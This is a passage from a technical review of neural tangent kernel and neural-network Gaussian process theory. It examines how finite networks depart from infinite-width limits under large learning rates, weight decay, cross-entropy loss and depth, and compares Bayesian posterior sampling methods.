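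They also tracked the kernel, using one minus the cosine similarity as the distance between two kernels. The kernel changed quickly for the first few epochs, then slowly at a roughly constant speed. The same two stages appeared when the learning rate stayed constant, so reductions in the learning rate do not explain the slowdown.

Vyas and colleagues dispute that there are two distinct stages. They trained their network on 64,000 images, extracted the kernel at many points during training and fitted each kernel to the full training set. For about the first 140 batches, less than half an epoch, the network's error was close to that of its initial kernel, and the extracted kernels hardly improved. After that, the extracted kernels' error fell along a nearly straight line when plotted against time on log-log axes, until the network fitted more than 95% of its training images.

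The choice of axes can explain much of this disagreement. Suppose the error falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of epochs. It then halves each time t quadruples, from epoch 1 to 4, from 4 to 16, and from 16 to 64. This looks like a sudden drop followed by a long, flat stretch on ordinary axes, but is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Vyas and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with the earlier measurements.

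But some of the evidence for an early transition does not depend on the kernel's accuracy. Fort and colleagues made two copies of a network and trained them on different random batches. When they made the copies at the very start of training, the error rose sharply along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. When they waited two or three epochs, this rise almost disappeared. Ordinary training also outperformed linearised training during these early epochs, even at a very low learning rate, but later the two gave similar results at low learning rates. A change of axes does not easily explain these results. The better-supported view is that something about the course of training settles within a few epochs, while the kernel continues to improve for much longer.

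### What the kernel taken after training can explain

Researchers call the empirical tangent kernel of a fully trained network its after-kernel. When Fort and colleagues linearised a partly trained network, the new model started with the accuracy the network had already reached. In a harder test, Vyas and colleagues discarded the network's outputs and fitted a new model from zero, using only the after-kernel. Its error was still close to the network's, whether they fitted it to the original training images or to the same number of new ones.

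Philip Long reached a similar result in *Properties of the After Kernel* (2021) with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. For a long time during training, the support vector machine using the after-kernel had a much lower test error than the network.

One reason the after-kernel performs well is that it already contains the network's answers. In a ReLU network without biases and with q layers of weights, the output scales as the q-th power of the weights, so calculus gives

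f(x) = (1/q) θ · ∇f(x),

where θ is the vector of weights. The trained function is therefore a weighted sum of its own gradients, which are the features that the after-kernel uses. The after-kernel also contains the term

q² f(x) f(x′)/‖θ‖²,

which is positive when the network assigns two images to the same side and negative when it assigns them to opposite sides. Fitting a new model with this kernel requires relatively little information from the labels, because the network has already used labels to build the kernel.

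The after-kernel is a useful summary of what a network has learned, and its accuracy suggests that changes in the kernel account for most of the network's advantage over its initial kernel. But it can't be used to predict the outcome of training, because the network has to be trained first. The after-kernel and the network can also have similar error rates without making the same predictions. In the experiment by Lauditi and colleagues, their predictions matched only with weight decay.

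No single after-kernel accounts for how networks improve with data, because in ordinary training the kernel itself improves as the dataset grows. Vyas and colleagues took after-kernels from networks trained on between 500 and about a million images and fitted each one to just 500 images. The kernels from larger training sets gave lower errors throughout this range. When the researchers instead kept one after-kernel and fitted it to more and more images, the exponents were only 0.103 for a kernel learned from 16,000 images and 0.097 for one learned from 64,000, although the second kernel was more accurate. Each kernel had already gained much of its accuracy from its original training set, so additional images could improve it only slowly.

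### Optimisation, uncertainty and forgetting

*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) tests three practical consequences that a fixed kernel would have beyond accuracy.

In the kernel regime, natural gradient descent, which rescales each step to account for how the parameters affect the outputs, provably converges faster than ordinary gradient descent. The proof requires the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to be positive and the network's gradients to change little within a certain distance of the initial weights. A measure of that change, relative to the smallest eigenvalue, must be at most 1/2. Wenger and colleagues estimated this measure by moving the weights that distance in random directions.

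The measure stayed above 1/2 for a network with one hidden layer and only 16 training examples, even with ten million hidden units. For a ten-layer wide residual network on 400 CIFAR-10 images, it was many orders of magnitude too large, and adding images increased it further. The proof therefore does not apply to these networks. Natural gradient descent may still converge quickly on them, because the conditions are sufficient for fast convergence but not necessary.

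The experiment on uncertainty used standard classification datasets instead of image models. An algorithm repeatedly chose an action by adding a multiple of the prediction's uncertainty to the predicted reward, which encourages it to try unfamiliar actions. When Wenger and colleagues set the multiple by a formula from NTK theory, it became so large that the algorithm mostly explored. It often did no better than random choice, and widening the network from 100 to 1,024 units made no visible difference. A small constant multiple worked best. This is mainly evidence against the formula's bounds, because the versions with a constant multiple also took their uncertainty from the empirical tangent kernel.

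The third test concerned forgetting, the loss of accuracy on old tasks when a network learns new ones. Earlier work had found that wide networks forget less, perhaps because their weights and kernels hardly change. Wenger and colleagues confirmed on rotated MNIST digits that a network with one hidden layer forgets less as its width increases, and that the relative change in its weights approaches zero.

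When wide residual networks were trained on sequences of tasks from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet for only a few epochs per task, wider networks forgot less, mainly because they had learned each task less well and had less accuracy to lose. With full training on each task, forgetting did not decrease with width, and the weights continued to change substantially even in networks wider than those in common use.

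### Newer measurements of width and loss

Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, looked for the width at which kernel behaviour begins to dominate. They trained fully connected networks with three and four layers on small subsets of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using Adam and cross-entropy, and averaged the results over 20 networks. At the point of lowest test loss, they measured two properties of the tangent kernel:

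- The trace ratio is the growth in the sum of the kernel matrix's diagonal entries during training, divided by the initial sum. It approaches zero if the kernel stays fixed.
- The effective rank measures how many eigenvectors contribute substantially to the kernel. If pᵢ is each eigenvalue's share of the total, the effective rank is exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

In narrow networks, the effective rank grew with width, which Nikolaou and colleagues interpret as a sign of feature learning. In wider networks, the effective rank levelled off, and the trace ratio declined roughly as width^−0.8 in three-layer networks and width^−0.7 in four-layer ones. Doubling the width therefore reduced the kernel's relative growth by about 40%. They place the transition between narrow and wide behaviour at a width of about 500 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and about 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

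The trend towards a fixed kernel begins at these widths, but the kernel is not yet constant. The trace measures only the kernel's size, so a kernel could change direction while its trace stays the same. In the three-layer network on CIFAR-10, the effective rank levelled off at a smaller width than where the trace ratio began to fall, so the transition did not happen at a single width. The training sets were small, which favours kernel behaviour. When Nikolaou and colleagues gave a small network more data, its kernel grew more during training, in line with the larger gaps that Lee and colleagues found on larger datasets.

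Whether the kernel stays fixed also depends on the loss function. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) shows that with cross-entropy, the empirical kernel does not converge to a fixed kernel throughout training, even as width goes to infinity. When the target probability is exactly 1, the outputs keep growing and the weights never converge.

Plenk and colleagues found that using target probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, instead of their penalty on the parameters, also keeps the kernel constant in wide networks. With two classes and a target of 0.9, for example, the loss is lowest when the outputs differ by ln 9 ≈ 2.2, a finite value that training can reach.

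But cross-entropy cannot explain all the failures in finite networks, because Samarin et al. and Vyas et al. used squared error and their networks still departed from their initial kernels.

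## Whether finite Bayesian networks follow the NNGP posterior

The NNGP posterior is a prediction about Bayesian networks, which have a posterior distribution over weights rather than a single trained set, so experiments on networks trained by gradient descent can neither confirm nor refute it. In 2017 Lee and colleagues noted that fully Bayesian training, unlike stochastic gradient descent, would guarantee that a network approaches the NNGP as its width grows. But the guarantee assumes a fixed dataset, and practical networks often have far more training examples than units per layer, so sampling experiments are needed to find out how Bayesian networks behave in that case.

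### How to sample, and what it costs

*Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* uses rejection sampling, the simplest exact method, on a one-dimensional problem. The method draws a network from the prior and keeps it with probability equal to the likelihood of the targets, scaled so that a perfect fit is always kept. The mean and covariance of the accepted networks approached those of the NNGP as width grew. Rejection sampling is infeasible for image datasets. If a random network had a 1/10 chance of fitting each target closely enough, independently of the others, only one network in 10²⁰ would fit 20 targets.

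Larger problems need methods that move through weight space step by step. Langevin dynamics, the noisy gradient descent with weight decay whose equilibrium is the posterior, is one. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) takes longer strides. It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape whose height is minus the log of the posterior density:

1. Give the particle a random velocity.
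2. Simulate its motion in many small steps, each of which needs the gradient over the full training set.
3. Accept the end point with a probability that corrects for numerical error in the simulation. Otherwise, stay at the old point.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on an image classifier using 512 TPUs. They set the length of each trajectory to π/2 times the prior's standard deviation, because in a Gaussian distribution with that standard deviation, such a trajectory covers a quarter of an oscillation and ends at a position independent of where it started. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 10⁻⁵, one sample took 70,248 gradient evaluations, each requiring as much computation as an epoch of ordinary training. Their three chains of 290 samples took as much computation as about 61 million epochs.

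Langevin sampling is simpler, but its samples can depend on the starting point for a long time. Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel (2023), in *Separation of scales and a thermodynamic description of feature learning*, ran convolutional networks for 300,000 to 400,000 epochs. In the deeper ones, the output layer took about 1,000 epochs to become independent of its earlier state, but the input layer could take a million or more, longer than the run. They therefore pooled 98 or 234 runs from different seeds.

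HMC can also sample poorly on small image problems when compute is limited. *When narrower is better* (2024) used HMC to classify 1,000 CIFAR-10 images as planes or cats from the red channel alone. The samples remained strongly correlated, and part of the measured error deviated from theory. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) reports a sampler up to ten times faster than earlier ones, but a tenfold reduction in the HMC run above would still leave about 6 million epochs.

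### Aitchison's case for finite width

Aitchison (2020), in *Why bigger is not always better*, argues that a finite Bayesian network can outperform the infinite one because the data can still change its hidden representations. His simplest example is a linear network with one hidden layer of n units. For fixed hidden weights W, its outputs are a Gaussian process with kernel XWWᵀXᵀ/n, where the rows of X are the inputs. Bayesian inference favours values of W that make the targets more probable, so the targets influence the kernel. As n grows, this influence disappears because WWᵀ/n tends to a fixed matrix.

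Aitchison tested this on 20 examples whose targets came from a random network with four hidden units. In one version he multiplied that network's inputs by 100, and in another he set all but one of the four input components to zero. The Bayesian networks received the original inputs, so their prior was wrong for the task. In both versions, predictions were best at some finite width and got worse as he added units beyond that width.

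The second version is a more serious problem for the NNGP than the first. In the first, typical outputs under the prior are far too small, which a user can fix by raising the weight variance. In the second, the kernel should not depend on three of the four input components, but it does at every choice of depth and weight variance.

The kernel can adapt less as width increases. In a deep linear network, the variance of a kernel entry under the prior is proportional to depth divided by width. With four layers and an average K(x, x) of 1, the standard deviation is about 0.35 at width 64 and 0.09 at width 1,024. Weight sharing helps preserve this variability when the image is similar across positions. Locally connected networks do not share weights, and Aitchison suggests that the resulting loss of variability may explain why Novak and colleagues found that these networks performed much like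 infinite ones.

For deep linear networks, he also calculated how far posterior sampling moves the kernels. When the width equals the number of outputs, the kernels change gradually across the layers, from the similarity of the inputs to the similarity of the labels. For example, if the label kernel is 16 times as strong as the input kernel in some direction and there are four layers of weights, each layer doubles the strength in that direction. When the width is much larger than the number of outputs, the kernels stay near the prior. A classifier with 512 units per layer and ten outputs has a width-to-output ratio of about 51, so this theory predicts little adaptation.

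His evidence from real images comes from a 34-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent. The correlation between the learned kernel and the infinite-width kernel was about 0.5 in the first block and almost zero by the last, where the kernel resembled the labels instead. By his own calculation, however, finding the single most probable weights reshapes the kernels at any width, whereas posterior sampling reshapes them less and less as width grows. The experiment therefore shows that trained networks adapt their kernels, but not how much a Bayesian network of the same size would.

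### When the dataset grows with the width

A kernel entry is an average over n units, so the prior log-probability of a given deviation from its typical value falls in proportion to n. The m training examples can offset this decrease by an amount proportional to m. If m stays fixed while n grows, the prior dominates and the NNGP is exact in the limit. If m and n grow together, the data still have some influence on the kernel. The fully connected networks in Lee and colleagues' 2020 comparison had about 22 training images per hidden unit in each layer.

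Qianyi Li and Haim Sompolinsky solved this joint limit for deep linear networks in 2021. With one hidden layer and one output, a short derivation gives the result. Write the output as

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ wᵢ hᵢ(x),

where the w's have prior variance 1 and the hidden units hᵢ are independent Gaussian processes with covariance K. For fixed output weights, f is a Gaussian process with covariance uK, where u is the average of the wᵢ². So the labels can influence the kernel only through its scale u. Under the prior, u is close to 1. Multiplying the prior density of u by the likelihood of noise-free targets y and finding the maximum for large m and n gives

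u = 1 − m/n + (m/n) r/u, with r = yᵀK(X, X)⁻¹y/m.

The number r compares the targets with what the prior expects. It averages 1 for targets drawn from the prior and is larger for targets that are bigger or rougher. The solutions for u are:

| Examples per hidden unit (m/n) | r = 0.25 | r = 1 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 1 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 1 | 3.26 |

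Rescaling the kernel by a factor u leaves the mean prediction unchanged but multiplies the posterior variance by u. A finite linear network can therefore have the same mean predictions as the NNGP but twice the variance.

Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, apply the same rescaling to ReLU networks, where it is only a heuristic. (Their printed equation for u divides by the number of examples where it should divide by the width.) On a two-class MNIST task, the theory closely matched the error of sampled networks. The error fell with width when the prior weight variance was small and rose when it was large. The table suggests that this is because small prior weights make the targets large relative to the prior, so u starts above 1 and falls towards 1 as the network widens, which reduces the variance of the predictions.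 With large prior weights, u starts below 1 and rises, which increases the variance. Whether a wider Bayesian network is better thus depends partly on how well the prior's scale suits the targets.

They also compared fully sampled networks with networks of the same width whose hidden weights stayed random. The random-feature networks did much worse, and their error diverged when the number of examples equalled the width. The fully sampled networks did about as well as the NNGP, so adapting the hidden weights here offset the harm from finite width but did not improve on infinite width.

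Nonlinear networks can change the kernel's shape as well as its scale. A finite network's prior is a mixture of Gaussian processes, and in *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks*, Fischer, Lindner and colleagues (2024) treat learning as the labels reweighting that mixture. They sampled fully connected networks with Langevin dynamics and measured how closely the kernels aligned with the labels, ignoring overall scale. On a small artificial task and on MNIST zeros and threes, the alignment was higher than for the NNGP kernel. On the artificial task, it increased with more data, narrower layers or smaller weight variance. These changes of shape can alter the mean prediction as well as the variance, but Fischer and colleagues tested only the kernels. Their approximation also requires far fewer examples than units.

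A comparison in *Beyond NNGP* (Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito, 2026) shows that the effect is easy to overestimate. The paper strengthens the likelihood in proportion to the width, which gives the labels the same kind of lasting influence, and proves that the most probable kernel then differs from the NNGP kernel unless all the targets are zero. For a ReLU network of width 128 trained on six points of a step function, posterior samples at one distant input had mean 1.936 and standard deviation 0.187 with the strengthened likelihood, and mean 1.879 and standard deviation 1.977 with the ordinary one.

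The tenfold difference in spread comes almost entirely from units. The output in the first case is divided by √128, and 1.977/√128 is 0.175. The difference in the means is also small. With a standard deviation of 1.977, the mean of even 1,000 independent samples has a standard error of 0.06, about the size of that difference. This experiment therefore gives little evidence that finite networks depart from the NNGP at ordinary likelihood strength.

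### Sampled convolutional networks

The two-layer convolutional networks of Seroussi and colleagues depart most clearly from the NNGP posterior. Each input consisted of 20 patches of 64 random numbers. The network applied its filters to each patch and gave every position its own output weights, as in CNN-VEC. The target was a linear function built from a single filter. With 800 or 1,600 training examples and several hundred channels, the sampled networks' root-mean-square test error fell to roughly half that of the NNGP.

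Their theory corrects the kernel instead of abandoning it. In the posterior, the filter weights remain Gaussian, but their variance along the target's filter grows by a factor of 1/(1 − χ), where χ is proportional to

(squared training error) × m²/(number of channels).

At χ = 0.5, for instance, the variance doubles. The kernel and the training error depend on each other, so one solves for both together and then does ordinary Gaussian process regression with the new kernel. The predictions matched the sampled networks well, even where the error was half the NNGP's. Because of the factor m², a network can have hundreds of channels and still be far from its infinite limit.

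The task favours adaptation because a network can solve most of it by finding one filter. There is less evidence from real images. Seroussi and colleagues sampled a five-layer Myrtle network with 256 channels, trained on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images. Its pre-activations were mostly close to Gaussian, but their means and variances clearly differed from those of untrained or infinitely wide networks. The study did not compare the network's predictions with the NNGP's, so it is unknown how much these differences affect accuracy or uncertainty.

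Fully connected networks should stay much closer to the NNGP. With the usual output scaling, the theory predicts strong adaptation only at widths of order 1, and Seroussi and colleagues had to shrink the output weights to see it in wide networks. This fits the earlier finding that averages of ordinary fully connected networks are about as accurate as their kernels.

### Posterior samples on CIFAR-10

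Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to sample the weights of a 20-layer residual network trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images without augmentation. They compared the averaged predictions of these samples with those of methods that need less computation. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method and HMC predict the same class. In the HMC row, agreement is between one chain and the other two.

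| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with HMC (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 70.9 |
| 50 networks trained from different seeds | 88.5 | 91.5 | 77.0 |
| Langevin dynamics with small batches | 89.3 | 91.5 | 78.8 |
| One trained network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

HMC was the most accurate on ordinary test images but the least accurate on corrupted ones. The chains seem to have explored the space of predictions well, since a standard diagnostic showed little difference between them for 91% of the predicted probabilities. But some individual weights had clearly not converged, and no diagnostic can rule out that the chains missed part of the posterior.

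The 89.6% is well above the CNN-GAP kernel's 78.0%, but the two results differ in architecture, loss and depth as well as width. Izmailov and colleagues did not compare their networks with an NNGP, and their set-up is poorly suited to that comparison. Their prior gives every weight the same variance instead of dividing it by the layer's width, so adding channels would not lead to the usual Gaussian process. They also used a cross-entropy loss, for which the NNGP posterior would have no closed form.

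No published study appears to have compared full-posterior samples on CIFAR-10 with the exact NNGP for the same architecture, prior and likelihood. Direct comparisons exist for small problems, such as regression with one-hidden-layer networks in *An Empirical Analysis of the Advantages of Finite- v.s. Infinite-Width* (2022). A convolutional network trained with squared error on one or two thousand images would be a more informative test, and the Langevin runs of Seroussi and colleagues suggest that it is computationally feasible.

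Approximations that need less compute cannot replace sampling. Mean-field variational inference fits an independent Gaussian to each weight. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites a proof that, for activations such as the hyperbolic tangent, the best such fit to a very wide network is the prior, whatever the data. The true posterior does depend on the data, and *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) uses its NNGP limit as a benchmark for variational methods. If a network fitted by variational inference differs from the NNGP, the cause may be a poor approximation.

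### Estimating a trained network's uncertainty

Someone who uses the NNGP variance as the uncertainty of a trained network assumes that the posterior of a finite Bayesian network resembles the NNGP posterior, and that the trained network resembles a draw from the finite network's posterior.

The first is reasonable for a wide fully connected network with few examples. With more data, the scale of the variance becomes wrong first, because the NNGP variance does not depend on the labels. Choosing the kernel's scale to maximise the probability of noise-free targets partly fixes this. It gives exactly r, the value that u approaches in the linear theory when examples greatly outnumber units. Rescaling cannot correct the kernel's shape, which needed to change in the convolutional experiments.

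The second assumption has less support. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, a single trained network disagreed with HMC on about 15% of test images and was overconfident, while the 50-network ensemble disagreed on 8 to 9%. *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that at infinite width, gradient descent and Bayesian inference give matching values for a summary measure of uncertainty on large datasets. This is encouraging for average uncertainty, but it does not show that the error bar at any particular input is correct.

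The NNGP can still give good uncertainty estimates for its own predictions. *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors* (2020) compared an NNGP classifier with a finite convolutional network on increasingly distorted CIFAR-10 images. Their accuracies were similar, but the NNGP's confidence matched its accuracy better throughout, so it was a poor guide to the finite network's confidence. For a network already in use, an ensemble of retrained copies gives a better-supported uncertainty estimate. Held-out data can show whether the NNGP's estimate, which takes less compute, comes close.

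## What moves finite networks away from both limits

Both K and Θ describe a network in which training does not change how similar the hidden-layer representations of different inputs are. If training changes those similarities by an amount that does not shrink with width, the network moves away from both kernels. Large learning rates, weight decay and cross-entropy loss can cause such a change in wide networks. Deeper networks and networks trained on larger datasets must be wider to stay near the limit. Under a different scaling of the weights, the kernel changes even at infinite width.

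### Large learning rates

With squared error, the linearised network diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the largest eigenvalue of the initial tangent kernel matrix. (If the loss is an average over examples, the matrix is divided by their number.) Ordinary networks often train well above this threshold. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explain how, using a network with one hidden layer of n units and no nonlinearity. In the simplest case there is one training example, with input 1 and target 0, and the output is

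f = (u · v)/√n.

The hidden weights u and output weights v start as independent Gaussians of variance 1. The loss is f²/2, and the tangent kernel is a single number, λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n, which starts near 2. A gradient step replaces u by u − ηfv/√n and v by v − ηfu/√n. Multiplying out gives two exact equations:

f_new = f (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n),

λ_new = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4).

(Bahri and colleagues print the second equation with η² in place of the first η, which does not follow from the update rules.) While f is of order 1 and n is large, the terms divided by n are negligible, so λ stays constant and each step multiplies f by 1 − ηλ. What happens next depends on the learning rate:

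- Below 2/λ₀, the output shrinks to zero while the kernel changes only by an amount of order 1/n. This is the lazy phase.
- Between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the output grows until f²/n is no longer small. Since ηλ is below 4, the second equation then lowers λ. Once ηλ has fallen below 2, the output shrinks and training converges. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult phase.
- Above 4/λ₀, the kernel grows along with the output, and training diverges.

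For example, take a width of 1,000 and start with f = 1 and λ = 2, so the thresholds are 1 and 2. With η = 0.4, each step reduces the output to about a fifth, and the kernel falls by less than 0.1% in total. With η = 1.5, the equations give:

| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output f | 1 | 4.0 | 14.1 | −19.2 | 8.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Kernel λ | 2.00 | 1.99 | 1.87 | 1.52 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

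The loss rises from 0.5 to about 185 before it falls to zero, and the kernel settles near 0.12. Near a good fit, the largest eigenvalue of the kernel approximates the largest curvature of the loss, so the network ends in a much flatter region than where it started.

Extra width delays this process only slightly. The output has to grow to roughly the square root of the width. Here it doubles at each step, so this takes about five steps at a width of 1,000 and ten at a width of a million. If the width goes to infinity while the number of steps stays fixed, the kernel never changes and the loss grows. But the kernel falls substantially, however wide the network is, when the number of steps increases with the logarithm of the width.

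With small learning rates, finite width changes the kernel by an amount of order 1/n, which Bahri and colleagues calculate from a series in powers of 1/n. During a catapult, all the terms of that series become comparable in size, so no finite number of them describes the training dynamics.

Lewkowycz and colleagues then tested deep nonlinear networks, including a fully connected ReLU network on MNIST and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. When the learning rate η was below 2/λ₀, the largest eigenvalue stayed constant early in training. When η was above 2/λ₀, the loss rose for fewer than ten steps and the eigenvalue ended below 2/η. ReLU networks could train at rates up to about 12/λ₀, three times the limit in the linear model. They also linearised a one-hidden-layer ReLU network at step ten, after the catapult had ended. For learning rates up to about 4/λ₀, the linearised network was as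 accurate as the original. A fixed kernel that differs from the initial one can therefore describe the rest of training.

The effect on accuracy is less uniform. With a fixed number of steps, the best learning rate was always in the catapult phase, but that comparison favours large rates because small ones leave the network close to its starting point. Lewkowycz and colleagues also compared rates while fixing the number of steps times the learning rate, and lowered the rate at the end to equalise the batch noise. The residual network still did best above 2/λ₀, but a plain convolutional network did equally well at all rates up to the maximum, so a flatter region did not make it more accurate.

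In the 2020 comparison by Lee and colleagues, learning rates above the critical value raised the accuracy of FCN and CNN-GAP by about 1 point in the standard parameterisation and 2 points in the NTK parameterisation. CNN-VEC gained about 5 points in the standard parameterisation but almost nothing in the NTK parameterisation. These experiments all used squared error. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) also finds a catapult effect with logistic loss, but only for linear networks, and the effect depends on whether a linear boundary can separate the classes.

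### Weight decay

Ordinary weight decay shrinks the random starting weights that determine the kernel. The diagonal regulariser in kernel regression instead corresponds to pulling the weights towards their starting values.

In a ReLU network with q layers of weights and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^q and the tangent kernel by c^(2q−2). With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.0005, decay alone shrinks the weights by 10% in about 2,100 steps. If the network has four layers of weights, this reduces the kernel to 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 of its initial size, whatever the width. Uniform shrinkage only rescales the kernel, but during longer training the gradient maintains the weights that help fit the data while the others keep shrinking, so the kernel's shape can change too.

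Lee and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10. The accuracies below, in percent, are for networks in the NTK parameterisation.

| Architecture | No weight decay | Weight decay | Weight decay and early stopping | Both, with a large learning rate | NTK regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 46.2 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 55.4 | 58.3 |
| CNN-VEC | 60.7 | 61.3 | 75.9 | 77.5 | 66.8 |
| CNN-GAP | 80.6 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 77.0 |

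Weight decay alone barely helped CNN-VEC, but allowing early stopping as well added 15 points. In the standard parameterisation, the same change added 10 points, from 57.2% to 67.1%. This may be because a network can fit more than 99% of its training images only when weight decay is weak, and early stopping removes the need to fit that many. Early stopping alone is unlikely to explain the 9-point lead over NTK regression, because the kernel's tuned diagonal regulariser already had much the same effect.

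Lee and colleagues put the benefit of weight decay alone at 1 to 2 points, but the FCN in the table gained 8, compared with only 2 in the standard parameterisation. They therefore multiplied the penalty on each layer's standard weights by the width of the layer below, which reproduces the penalty of the NTK parameterisation. This made weight decay more useful for standard networks. Combining weight decay with a large learning rate usually gave more than the sum of their separate gains, but Lee and colleagues don't explain why.

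### Cross-entropy loss

With cross-entropy and a target probability of exactly 1, no finite output minimises the loss, so the output keeps growing, though slowly. Suppose there is one training example of the positive class, the kernel is fixed at 4 and the output starts at zero. The output then follows

df/dt = 4/(1 + exp(f)),

and reaches 5 after about 38 units of time and 10 after about 5,500. A kernel value of 4 means that the gradient has length 2, so an output of 10 requires the weights to move a distance of at least 5. The required distance keeps increasing, and at any finite width the linear approximation eventually fails.

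*Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* proves that the empirical kernel of fully connected and residual ReLU networks eventually differs from Θ by at least an amount that does not depend on width. The proof is by contradiction. If the kernel stayed close to Θ at all times, its smallest eigenvalue would stay positive, which would force the weights to grow without limit, and this contradicts the assumption that the kernel stays close. The theorem applies to training that never stops. Over a fixed period, the kernel of a wide enough network can still stay nearly constant.

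Plenk and colleagues show that a wide network avoids this if training either penalises distance from the starting weights or uses target probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Label smoothing, a common technique, produces such targets by moving a little probability from the correct class to the others. Their theorem does not cover ordinary weight decay, and it applies to the outputs before the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

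One experiment tested label smoothing and a penalty on a fully connected network that classified MNIST digits as odd or even. With targets of 0 and 1, the kernel kept growing. With label smoothing, it settled at a value noticeably different from its initial one. With a penalty of strength 0.01, it stayed almost constant even at a fairly small width.

Label smoothing is probably less effective because a flatter loss near the minimum requires a wider network. With two classes and a target probability p, the curvature at the minimum is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for p = 0.9 and about 0.01 for p = 0.99. Lighter smoothing should therefore require more width.

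### Depth relative to width

The infinite-width theorems fix the depth and let the width grow. In a network that is both deep and wide, small random deviations in each layer can accumulate. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Hanin and Nica, 2019) proved that in randomly initialised ReLU networks, the standard deviation of the tangent kernel is exponential in the ratio of depth to width. Doubling both depth and width leaves that ratio unchanged, so the wider network is not necessarily closer to the limit.

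The initial weight variance matters as well. As the gradient passes back through a layer, its mean square changes by a factor

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(u)²],

which is σ_w²/2 for ReLU. If χ is below 1, the gradient vanishes with depth, and the network is in the ordered phase. If χ is above 1, the gradient explodes, and the network is in the chaotic phase. The boundary between them is called the edge of chaos. In a 30-layer ReLU network, the overall factor is about 0.0002 for σ_w² = 1.5 and about 190,000 for σ_w² = 3.

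*Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (Seleznova and Kutyniok, 2020) measured how much the initial kernel of fully connected networks varied over 200 random initialisations. In the ordered phase, it varied little at any depth. In the chaotic phase, the ratio of the kernel's mean square to its squared mean grew exponentially with depth divided by width. At the edge of chaos, the kernel's standard deviation was a fraction of its mean even in very deep networks.

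They then trained networks of width 256 on 128 MNIST images. The kernel's relative change was small in the ordered phase and large in the chaotic phase, where it increased with depth. They conclude that NTK theory describes deep networks in the ordered phase and shallow ones in the chaotic phase. But most of their 20-layer networks in the ordered phase could not reach a low training loss. That their kernels changed little is therefore weak support for the theory, since these networks also learned little.

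Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, extended these tests to convolutional networks with averaged outputs, 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 channels. The task was to classify 2,048 CIFAR-10 images as aeroplanes or frogs. They set each network's learning rate to one over the largest eigenvalue of its initial kernel, well within the lazy phase, and trained it until the mean squared error fell to 0.1 or for 100,000 steps.

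As in fully connected networks, the initial kernel varied more as the ratio of depth to width increased, except in the ordered phase. At the edge of chaos, networks of different widths fell on nearly the same curve when plotted against that ratio. Matveev and colleagues also measured how much the kernel rotated during training, defined as one minus the cosine similarity, and found that rotation generally increased with the ratio in all three cases. With 256 channels in the ordered phase, adding layers increased rotation about tenfold but hardly changed the initial variation, so a predictable initial kernel does not guarantee that the kernel will remain stable during training.

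The ordered-phase result seems to contradict Seleznova and Kutyniok. Architecture does not explain the difference, since Matveev and colleagues found the same increase in fully connected networks. The two studies measured change differently. Seleznova and Kutyniok also used the same learning rate of 0.00001 for every network, so training may have stopped in many of them before the kernel could rotate.

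When depth was small relative to width, the convolutional kernels barely rotated, but their size changed by an amount comparable to their initial size. At the edge of chaos and in the chaotic phase, the kernels of comparable fully connected networks kept their direction and size. This may partly explain why the theory fits fully connected networks better than convolutional ones, although the experiments covered only one task. Residual networks can also behave differently. Matveev and colleagues cite proofs that, with suitably scaled skip connections, taking depth and width to infinity in either order gives the same result.

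### Dataset size relative to width

A larger dataset places more constraints on the same weights. If a linearised network fits its targets exactly, the squared distance its weights travel is

(y − f₀(X))ᵀ Θ̂₀(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

The squared distance needed to fit the data can only increase as examples are added. In the two-point example with zero initial output, fitting the target +1 at 0 degrees takes a squared distance of 1/4 = 0.25. Also fitting −1 at 90 degrees raises it to 2/3.363 = 0.59.

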